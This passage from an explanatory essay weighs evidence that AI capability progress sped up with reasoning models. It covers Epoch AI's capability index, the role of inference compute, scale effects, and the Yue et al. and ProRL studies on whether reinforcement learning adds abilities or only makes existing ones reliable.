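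The estimated date, April 2024, is five months before o1-preview was released, and Epoch AI writes only that the acceleration "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models and with greater use of reinforcement learning generally. The method assumes the trend changes at one point. Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous, in which case the date may not correspond to any particular event.

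The gap between reasoning models and others is better evidence. Epoch AI found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures, "seemingly driven by reasoning models". On the index, models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year. But this isn't a controlled comparison. Companies had a commercial reason to put their best data and largest budgets into reasoning models, and other models may have improved slowly because developers had lost interest in them.

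Outsiders cannot easily correct for this, because companies disclose little about how much computing they use in training. Reasoning models also use more computing each time they answer. A version of o3 that used 172 times as much computing as the ordinary version scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, about 12 points higher. Some of the improvement that seems to come from a better architecture therefore comes from using more computing per question.

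A point on the index may also not represent the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. *General capability* compares the index's units to IQ points, because the distance between two scores depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. A rise in IQ from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. If points near the top of the index are easier to gain than points lower down, some of the acceleration reflects the scale rather than faster progress.

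### Does the training add abilities or bring them out?

Reasoning training rewards a model for correct answers that it has already managed to produce at least once. It may therefore only make rare successes common. Researchers test this by giving the models before and after training many attempts at each problem and counting the problems they solve at least once. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

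1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. The success rate on a single attempt measures something close to reliable range, while the rate of succeeding at least once in hundreds of attempts measures demonstrated range.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how models did on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but with many attempts the original models caught up and often solved more. The researchers concluded that the training had made the models find good answers more efficiently but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training a model on reasoning written by a stronger model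 widened that range.

A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by luck. In the AIME, an American mathematics contest often used in such tests, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer 23% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read some of the original models' reasoning on the hardest problems. They found at least one sound solution to most of those problems, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole result.

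Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, on logic puzzles, science and instruction-following as well as mathematics and code. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the original failed to solve in every attempt the researchers gave it. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the original was already strong, the trained model could solve a narrower range of problems, as Yue and colleagues had found.

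The two results therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. Short training on familiar kinds of problems seems mostly to make existing abilities reliable, while long training on unfamiliar kinds can add new abilities. Neither result settles whether this is true of systems such as o1 or Astra, because both studies used much smaller open models, and the model in *ProRL* had already learned from a larger model's reasoning.

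Most benchmarks give credit for one answer per question, so they cannot distinguish greater reliability from new ability. If a model went from solving certain problems once in fifty attempts to solving them every time, its score on Epoch AI's index would rise nearly as much as if it had started out unable to solve them.
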